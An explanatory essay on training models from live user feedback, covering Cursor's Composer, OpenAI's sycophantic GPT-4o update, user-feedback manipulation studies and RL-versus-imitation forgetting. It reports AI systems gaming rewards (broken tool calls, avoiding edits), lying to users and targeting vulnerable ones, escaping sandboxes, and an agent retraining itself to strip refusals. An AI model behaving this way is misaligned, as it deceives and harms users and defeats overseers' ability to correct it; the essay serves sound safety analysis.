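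The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or use the terminal. The engineers originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures never counted against it.

If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, a proper attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns $0.2-0.8=-0.6$ on average, while a broken call is worth 0. The model could learn to make broken calls even though its trainer never received any, likely because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1. Each recorded failure made proper attempts at hard tasks less likely, which raised the probability of other outputs, including broken calls.

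Cursor's engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and scoring them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the problem.

In the second hack, Composer learned to avoid penalties by asking the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This looked more like good behaviour than the first hack, because programmers often want a question when their request is vague, but the share of responses that contained edits began to fall.

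With a reward like Tab's, the avoidance would stop by itself, because a suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance is worth making. Composer's reward had no such threshold, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to an unspecified quirk in the reward function. They say that editing would have declined steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function until the behaviour stabilised.

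They argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also easier to catch. In simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack alerts the developers to a problem.

This is only partly convincing. Users would notice an agent that kept failing to open files, but they have much less reason to complain about a sensible question, and in that case the engineers' monitoring revealed the problem. The hack could also have improved one of the measures in the A/B tests. If Cursor counts the share of *edits* that stay in the codebase, an agent that avoids risky edits will score better without programming any better. Cursor hasn't said whether it counts this way, or whether the hack appeared before or after those tests.

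Hacks in simulated tasks are sometimes noticed too. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor created tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to write it again. The model once used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. The engineers found both hacks with monitoring tools that use AI agents, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

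Jackson and colleagues also point out that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. Both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Even a reward that tracks users' approval perfectly can mislead, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Longer tasks give rarer feedback

In March 2026, most Composer sessions were short, and feedback on an edit arrived within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Users would then give feedback fewer times, but each piece of feedback would be more informative because they would be judging finished work.

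Longer tasks also conflict with short cycles. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five hours, the checkpoint that started the task will be out of date before the user sees the result. Cursor can wait for the result, which lengthens the cycle, or train on data from an older version. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the team was shortening the cycle for now, while it worked out the right training settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew longer.

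The other difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which actions led to the final result. The policy gradient needs an advantage for every action, but a user usually gives one verdict on the whole job. The simplest approach is to give every action the same advantage. Suppose Composer makes 300 tool calls, one of them to a tool that doesn't exist, and finishes the job successfully. The update then makes all 300 calls more likely, including the mistaken one. Over many attempts, the mistake should do slightly worse than the alternatives, but its effect on the final result is so small that detecting it takes a great deal of data.

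The problem grows with the length of the job. Composer 2 has a context window of about 200,000 tokens, but it can continue for millions by summarising its own work and starting again from the summary.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method it calls targeted textual feedback, which works on one step at a time. In the case of the missing tool, it goes as follows.

1. Find the step where the model called a tool that doesn't exist.
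2. Insert a short hint into the text before that step, such as a reminder with a list of the available tools.
3. Run the same model on the text with the hint. It now gives the missing tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one.
4. Train the model on the original text, without the hint, to move its probabilities at that step towards the ones it had with the hint.

This is a form of distillation in which the model acts as its own teacher. The training loss is a KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose that without the hint the model gives the missing tool a probability of 0.6, the right tool 0.3 and everything else 0.1, and that with the hint these become 0.05, 0.85 and 0.1. The divergence of the first set from the second is

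$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.05}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.85}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}\approx1.18$$

The loss falls to zero as the model learns to make the same choices without the hint that it would have made with it. The ordinary reward for the whole job still applies. Cursor used the method for a range of behaviours, including coding style and how the model communicates with users.

The method suits mistakes that are easy to locate and to correct in a sentence. It is less clear how it would help when a poor design decision in the first hour of a job causes trouble only in the tenth, because something has to identify that decision before anyone can write the hint. Cursor says it used the method to train Composer 2.5, but it hasn't published a comparison of training with and without the method or said whether the live loop uses it.

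### A thousand cycles

A five-hour cycle is fast for a product release but slow for reinforcement learning. A thousand cycles take about 208 days. The table compares this with other loops. A SONA checkpoint can contain many small updates, so its row shows how often new weights appear rather than how much training went into them.

| Loop | One cycle | 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Composer in simulation | 5–15 minutes | 3.5–10 days |
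| SONA, music recommendations | 10 minutes | 7 days |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5–2 hours | 63–83 days |
| Composer with live users | 5 hours | 208 days |

A problem that appears only after a thousand updates would therefore show up within days in simulation but take about seven months in the live loop. Few versions of Composer have lasted that long. On 8 July 2026, about four months after Jackson and colleagues described the loop, Cursor removed Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 from its documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). If Cursor had updated Composer 2.5 every five hours since its release in May, the model would reach its thousandth update only around the end of the year.

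New versions may also discard the training from live users. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor can reuse what it learned from one version, such as a better reward function, to train the next, but it hasn't said that any weights learned from live users carried over. A fresh start would remove damage that had built up over many updates, but it would also hide that damage from researchers.

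Cursor has not published how many consecutive cycles it has run on one model, how often a checkpoint fails the tests, or how often it has had to withdraw one after release. It also hasn't reported whether Composer lost any abilities during retraining, such as skill in a programming language that few of its users write. The tests before release may cover this, but outsiders can't tell. The reward is also mostly secret, and Cassano declined to discuss it in the interview.

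Forgetting may matter less to Cursor than it would to the maker of a general assistant. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the company cares about one task, software engineering inside Cursor, and wants to devote all of the model's capacity to it. On that view, it would help if Composer forgot how to write poetry, because that would free capacity for coding. Software engineering is still a much broader task than choosing songs, so Composer is closer to a general-purpose model than the recommenders are.

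### What Cursor and Cognition have reported since June 2026

Cursor's newer models have used user data in a more conventional way. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, trained jointly with Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, much of it recording how programmers work with agents, and the reinforcement learning took place in constructed environments. The announcement does not mention updates from live use. Cursor also promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of that size.

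SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The editor then gained two more models. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes further training on curated data, then imitation of example answers, then reinforcement learning on a wide range of agent tasks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports a longer run of reinforcement learning for the next model, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions live updates. Cursor took the name Grok Build at the end of November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). It is unclear from these announcements whether the five-hour loop is still running.

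Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, also changes its models in response to users, but does so between releases. In March 2026 it gave a small group of users early access to a model that tended to overthink and check its work too often, and asked for feedback (Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*). *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) says that the company then repeated all the later training from scratch instead of patching that model, this time with the user's experience as one of the goals.

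A later model, SWE-1.7, drew complaints that it explored too much of the codebase on simple tasks. Its successor came out in September. On one of Cognition's benchmarks it made its first real edit after a median of 18 steps at its medium effort setting, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Part of the new training was a reward that subtracts the cost of an attempt:

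$$R=S-\lambda_e C$$

$S$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda_e$ is the penalty per unit of cost at effort level $e$. With a penalty of 0.1 per dollar, a successful attempt gets a reward of 0.8 if it costs $2 and 0.5 if it costs $5. This encourages the model to stop exploring once it has enough information. People chose the formula and the penalties, whereas in Cursor's loop users' reactions change the weights within hours.

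Cognition based the reward for SWE-check, a bug-finding model, partly on the behaviour of its own staff. It measured how long they waited before switching away from the tool, and penalised delay accordingly. Its training partner, Applied Compute, says the two companies used public code and no customer code. This makes the training somewhat less realistic but avoids the privacy problem of training on customers' sessions.

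Cognition's most recent model, SWE-2.1, trained for many days on tasks lasting from a few minutes to many hours. Earlier runs often became unstable because the length of the model's attempts fluctuated, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) attributes the longer run to better control of length. The company also repeatedly had the model try to break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it trains. The model found new ways out four times during training, and each time an automatic alert brought in the researchers. A coding agent that learns from live sessions works with its users' own files, so finding a similar way out could do real damage before anyone responded.

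## An update that learned to flatter: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people even when this didn't help them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

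OpenAI's staff monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and they spread the work over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

People, rather than an automatic loop, chose the changes in this update, trained the model, tested it and decided to release it. GPT-4o had received only five major updates since its launch in May 2024. The case is therefore evidence about a reward based on users' approval and about the checks before a release, both of which an automatic loop would need, but it doesn't show how such a loop would behave.

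### What changed in training

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. During reinforcement learning, the reward depends on several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

The April update changed how training used user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

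A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share $w$ of the total reward, the candid reply leads by

$$(1-w)(0.8-0.6)+w(0.6-0.9)=0.2-0.5w$$

Suppose $w$ starts at zero and two changes each add 0.25 to it. With either change alone, the candid reply stays ahead by 0.075. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

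OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. A user can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading a reply, but may need weeks to find out that a business plan it praised was bad.

### Why the checks let it through

The update generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release. None of the offline tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

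The A/B test also looked good, because the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A release check that uses the same measure as the reward can show that training raised the measure but not whether the measure is misleading.

Some of the expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

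Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good.

### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The policy then learns to score well on that reward model, while a KL penalty keeps it close to a reference model.

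A standard result gives the policy that this training would reach if it worked perfectly:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a reply, $r$ its reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

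Suppose the reference model endorses a user's mistake in 10% of its replies, and these replies earn 0.2 more reward than the others. With $\beta=0.1$, training raises their weight relative to the others by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the new model endorses the mistake in 45% of its replies. If the developer then makes this model the reference and trains again with the same penalty, the rate rises to 86%. A modest preference for agreement could compound this way in a continual loop if the reference moved with the model.

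A model can learn to flatter even if people don't want flattery for its own sake. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training a model to be warmer made it more likely to go along with factual errors in emotional conversations.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, five months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and had it talk with users played by other language models. After each round, they labeled the especially satisfying conversations thumbs up and the especially unsatisfying ones thumbs down. They then used KTO, a method that learns from single good or bad examples instead of comparisons, to make replies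 like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The updated model produced the next round of conversations.

The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations of four types. In one, a user in a therapy-like conversation wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In another, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and received an error message that the user couldn't see. The other two involved advice about risky decisions and questions about politics.

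Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the harmful plans because the simulated users rewarded support. It also learned to lie by saying the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues got similar results with the Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights.

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy conversations with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful plans. Short descriptions of the users implied that these few were gullible or overdependent and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful plans only when talking to the vulnerable users, and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

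A simple calculation helps explain why so few users are enough. Suppose encouragement earns 1 point more than honest advice from a vulnerable user and 0.25 less from anyone else. If the model can't tell them apart and 2% of users are vulnerable, encouragement scores $0.98\times0.25-0.02\times1=0.225$ points lower on average. It would score higher only if more than 20% were vulnerable. Once the model can recognise the vulnerable users, encouraging them earns more points than honest advice, however few of them there are. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may have plenty of information to identify them.

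Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, with limited success. Mixing existing safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather.

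Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often gave the trained models about the same scores as before training, and showed no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety data improved some scores even though the harmful behaviour remained, so a developer relying on those tests could have approved a worse model.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues chose situations where harm was likely to earn approval, and they call the feedback in the risky-advice setting unrealistic. The experiments showed that targeting can arise from an ordinary training method, but they did not measure how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from real people taught models to mislead their evaluators, though in settings with lower stakes.

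### A production system that limits its own reward

Meta has been more cautious in training chat characters on its users' behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. The main reward comes from trained annotators who compare replies. Meta also built models to predict users' reactions, but found the data noisy. It ultimately used only two of these models, which predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, to select examples for imitation.

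Even this reward was misleading once. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. Another reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test, a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The new version had learned to exploit errors in the first reward model and used far too many emojis.

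Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit and raised engagement again. This kind of limit suits an automatic loop because software can check it before every release.

It wouldn't necessarily have stopped the GPT-4o update, though. An A/B test caught version 12 because it did badly with real users, whereas people who tried the new GPT-4o liked it. Meta's goal is also engagement. The main response measures Nie and colleagues list include emojis, preachiness and positive sentiment, but not sycophancy. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, which could reflect better conversation, more flattery or both.

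### Coordinated votes and fading refusals

A model that learns from feedback can also learn from people who want it to behave badly. A large service may receive millions of ratings, but only a few concern any one obscure subject. Suppose two answers to a question about a small company each receive 100 genuine ratings, with 70% approval for answer A and 40% for answer B. If a group adds 50 thumbs up for B and 50 thumbs down for A, B's approval rises to 60% and A's falls to 47%. Those 100 extra votes would barely change the service's overall statistics.

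Williams and colleagues point out that users could also deliberately or accidentally train a model to behave harmfully only with people who share their profile. Filtering out fake accounts helps, as does limiting the influence of any one account or topic. Meta caps each character at 3% of its training conversations. It does this to balance the data, but a similar limit would make coordinated voting harder.

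A model's refusals can weaken even if nobody attacks the system. People who ask for something dangerous are unlikely to reward a refusal, so training on their approval makes refusals less likely. Training on other subjects can also weaken refusals through catastrophic forgetting. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* cites work by Betley and colleagues showing that fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly.

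Reducing refusals can be an improvement. On user conversations, Meta cut the share of replies that needlessly refused a harmless request from over 20% to under 5%. A training loop that rewards such a reduction also needs tests of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent was asked to fix an application and, without being told to, retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and the agent itself. In the experiments, such retraining removed a learned refusal.

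### Approving a model that keeps changing

If a model changes every two hours, a week of safety testing ends 84 versions later.

OpenAI's current process has more safeguards than it did in 2025, but it still works by approving particular models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to each wider stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before staff can use a model outside its sandbox, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade security restrictions and replays recorded coding work to see how the model behaves. Public release requires further tests, including some by outside organisations for the most capable models.

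Continual learning doesn't fit these stages well. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on a model under training to behave as intended. A model that learns from its users is still being trained while the public uses it, so its operator can't isolate it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For a run with no planned end, someone would have to decide how often developers must produce this documentation.

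A loop that runs every two hours makes about 4,400 releases a year, too many for people to review each one. They could instead approve the loop's reward, automatic tests, permitted amount of change and stopping conditions. Testing each checkpoint separately, as Cursor does with Composer, can miss a slow decline.

If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each update reduces that rate by a thousandth of its current value, then at five updates a day the model would refuse only about 16% after a year. By the formula applied earlier to Composer's A/B tests, detecting a single step, from 99% to 98.9%, would take about 166,000 test prompts per version. Comparing the model with a fixed checkpoint from 30 updates earlier would take only about 440 prompts per version, because the rate would have fallen from 99% to about 96%.

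An operator could also limit the KL divergence from the last version that people had fully reviewed, and stop releases when the model exceeded that limit. But an average over all conversations can hide a serious change in a few. Suppose the model whose rate of endorsing mistakes rose from 10% to 86% had changed this way with only 2% of users. For the choice between endorsing and correcting, the divergence would be about 1.59 with those users but only 0.03 averaged over everyone. Tests therefore have to cover vulnerable users separately, and someone has to think of those users in advance.

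The third requirement is fast rollback. In the 24 hours OpenAI needed to restore the old GPT-4o, a loop that updates every two hours would have completed 12 more updates. The operator can shorten the delay by keeping the previous weights loaded. If the reward is at fault, the operator also has to stop training, remove the affected records and correct the reward before restarting, because otherwise the restored model would learn to flatter again.

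Once somebody gives the order, OpenAI can now halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds, 日本時事新聞 reports. Recognising the problem and deciding to act may take much longer. When a model under training reached the internet in September 2026, a monitor detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. That model had broken a rule that software could monitor, whereas OpenAI needed a weekend of user reactions to recognise the problem with GPT-4o.

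The only warning before launch came from testers who talked with the model and disliked something they couldn't measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a wider set of methods, including simulated deployment and audits that look for bad behaviour. Those may catch more, but OpenAI's promise to act on testers' impressions still depends on testers having time to form them. If a new version came out every two hours, a team that spent one day with each version could try at most one in 12.

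## Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation on a single new task

How much an update damages a model's old skills may depend on where the training data comes from. Two research groups independently found that a language model loses far less of its existing ability when it learns a new task through reinforcement learning on its own attempts than through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers.

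### Four new tasks

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained copies of OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots, to pick up a can in simulation. For each task, they trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and others by reinforcement learning.

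For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right result. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. There was no KL penalty, so any tendency to stay near the starting point had to come from the learning itself.

Six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks measured forgetting in the language models. They covered common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), following instructions (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval). The robot model was tested on opening and closing drawers.

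A training run may forget little only because it learned little of the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of copies of the model with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. For each method, they plotted the Pareto frontier, the set of copies that no other copy beats on the new task without doing worse on the old ones.

As the new skill improved, scores on the old benchmarks hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some old ability at moderate accuracy on the new task, then lost it quickly as accuracy rose further. SFT on chemistry gave the same trade-off between new and old abilities in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

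### Predicting how much a model will forget

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. Finding one took far more training runs than were practical with language models, so they built a toy problem called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many policies get a perfect score.

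They first trained the network on both this parity task and FashionMNIST, which involves recognising clothing. Then they trained it further on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at FashionMNIST. One SFT version learned to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another learned from labels chosen at random, either 0 or 4 for even digits and either 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer with the right parity. Each method had about 500 results, including checkpoints from partway through training.

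The best predictor was the average KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the new task, $x$ one of its inputs, $\pi_0$ the base model and $\pi$ the trained one. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against this quantity, the results of every method fell on a single curve, a relationship they call an empirical forgetting law. The curve has an $R^2$ of 0.96, so it accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71.

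The other candidates did worse on the toy problem:

| Predictor of forgetting | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between the outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in the weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

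Other researchers had noticed that reinforcement learning seems to change only a small fraction of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a compact number format that rounds away very small changes. When they used a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared but performance stayed the same, so sparsity couldn't explain the difference in forgetting.

The law would be convenient for an operator because it requires no data from the old tasks, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose model knows how to do. It uses the new task's inputs, which are already in the training set.

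A correlation doesn't show that staying close to the base model prevents forgetting, so the researchers tested this directly. For each image, they calculated "oracle" labels, which are always correct but otherwise match the base model's preferences as closely as possible. A network trained by SFT on these labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. At least on this toy problem, then, how much imitation makes a model forget depends on which answers it imitates.

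### Its own answers, or its mistakes?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the result. The model learns from its own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by comparing four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Answers from the current model | Fixed answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
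| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the model and trains only on the correct ones. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence than SimPO and SFT. Learning from mistakes made little difference to forgetting.

### Why sampling keeps the model close

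Suppose a question has four possible answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are correct. If the model samples many answers and discards the wrong ones, four-fifths of the remainder will be the first answer and one-fifth the second. A policy that matches this remainder has probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. Its divergence from the base model is

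$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}=\ln2\approx0.69$$

If a demonstrator always gives the second answer, SFT pushes the model towards probabilities of 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)=\ln10\approx2.30$. Both policies are always right, but the SFT policy has moved much further. If the demonstrator had always given the first answer, the divergence would have been only $\ln2.5\approx0.92$. With SFT, the distance depends on how likely the model already was to give the demonstrator's answers.

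Shenfeld and colleagues prove a lemma that generalises the first calculation. The lemma applies to a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a model with some chance of being correct. Sampling from the model and discarding wrong answers gives the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the original model among all policies that give only correct answers.

A theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues extends this to repeated training. It treats policy gradient learning as two alternating steps: reweight the model's answers towards the correct ones, then fit the model to the result. This process converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting point, among those the model can represent, if such a policy exists, each fit is exact or the errors add up to a finite total, and the possible policies form an exponential family, a class with convenient geometry. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge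 that the policies a neural network can represent generally don't form such a family, so the theorem explains a tendency but guarantees nothing about a real language model.

The condition on the fit matters too, because ordinary training takes one small step towards the reweighted answers and then samples again. Suppose the model in the example has a separate adjustable score behind each answer's probability. On average, a policy gradient step raises the first answer's score four times as much as the second's, because the model gives the first answer four times as often. The first answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the second, and the policy may end up nearer to a divergence of 0.92 than 0.69, which is still well below 2.30.

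The theory also doesn't match the law exactly, because the lemma and theorem put the trained model first in the KL divergence, whereas the law puts the base model first. In the example, the law's version would be infinite for both policies, since each gives zero probability to answers that the base model sometimes gave. If both policies instead left a probability of 0.01 on each wrong answer, and the demonstrator's policy also left 0.01 on the first answer, the law's divergence would be about 1.28 for the reweighted policy and 2.87 for the imitator. The reweighted policy would still have the lower divergence, and on ParityMNIST the two versions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

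### The same comparison on Llama and Qwen

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with GRPO on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. The new tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After training a model on one of these tasks, they tested it on the other two, on competition mathematics and on two safety benchmarks, which check whether it still handles harmful requests properly. The SFT examples came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.

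The table gives the results for the two largest models in percentage points. "Loss" is the average fall on the other tests, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
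| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved performance on IFEval more than reinforcement learning did, but it caused larger losses on all the other tasks tested. In a separate test of conversation, Llama 8B won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training on Countdown. It won none after SFT on Countdown and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same task.

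Chen and colleagues used a small KL penalty, but removing it changed little except when Llama models learned IFEval. They also tried REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy gradient method, which learned less than GRPO and, in most cases, also forgot very little. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they concluded that on-policy data was the main cause of the reduced forgetting.

Their explanation begins with the two directions of KL divergence. SFT minimises the divergence with the target first, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to any answer that is likely under the target. This is called "mode-covering", a mode being a peak in a distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence with the model first, which penalises the model for giving answers that are unlikely under the target. This is called "mode-seeking". Reinforcement learning forgets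 less on a single new task, even though one might expect a mode-seeking method to forget more by abandoning an old peak for a new one.

Chen and colleagues compared the two training objectives in a simulation with bell curves. When the model started with a single peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT. By the time the model's overlap with the new target had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.70 with reinforcement learning and 0.64 with SFT. The result reversed when the model started with two peaks, a large one for old knowledge and a small one some way from the new target. SFT stretched the small peak and took probability from the large one, whose overlap with the old target fell by 0.12. Reinforcement learning moved the small peak to the new target and left the large one almost unchanged. When the new target was further away, reinforcement learning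 began to forget as well.

A language model has presumably learned many peaks, which makes the second case more realistic. But the peaks in the simulation share one fixed amount of probability, whereas a language model has a separate distribution for every prompt. Learning a puzzle therefore doesn't take probability away from answers about history. Any damage to those answers comes through the shared weights, which the simulation leaves out.

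### How fresh does the data have to be?

Chen and colleagues also tested two ways of using a model's own answers that take less computation. In Self-SFT, the model answers every question five times before training, then learns to imitate its correct answers. This still caused severe forgetting. In Iterative-SFT, the model generates new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the questions). In tests on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

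With one answer for each of the 12,000 MMLU questions, an epoch in batches of 128 would take about 94 updates. Data that is a few dozen updates old may therefore be fresh enough to protect old skills. This is encouraging for systems such as SONA, whose data is always a few versions behind the model.

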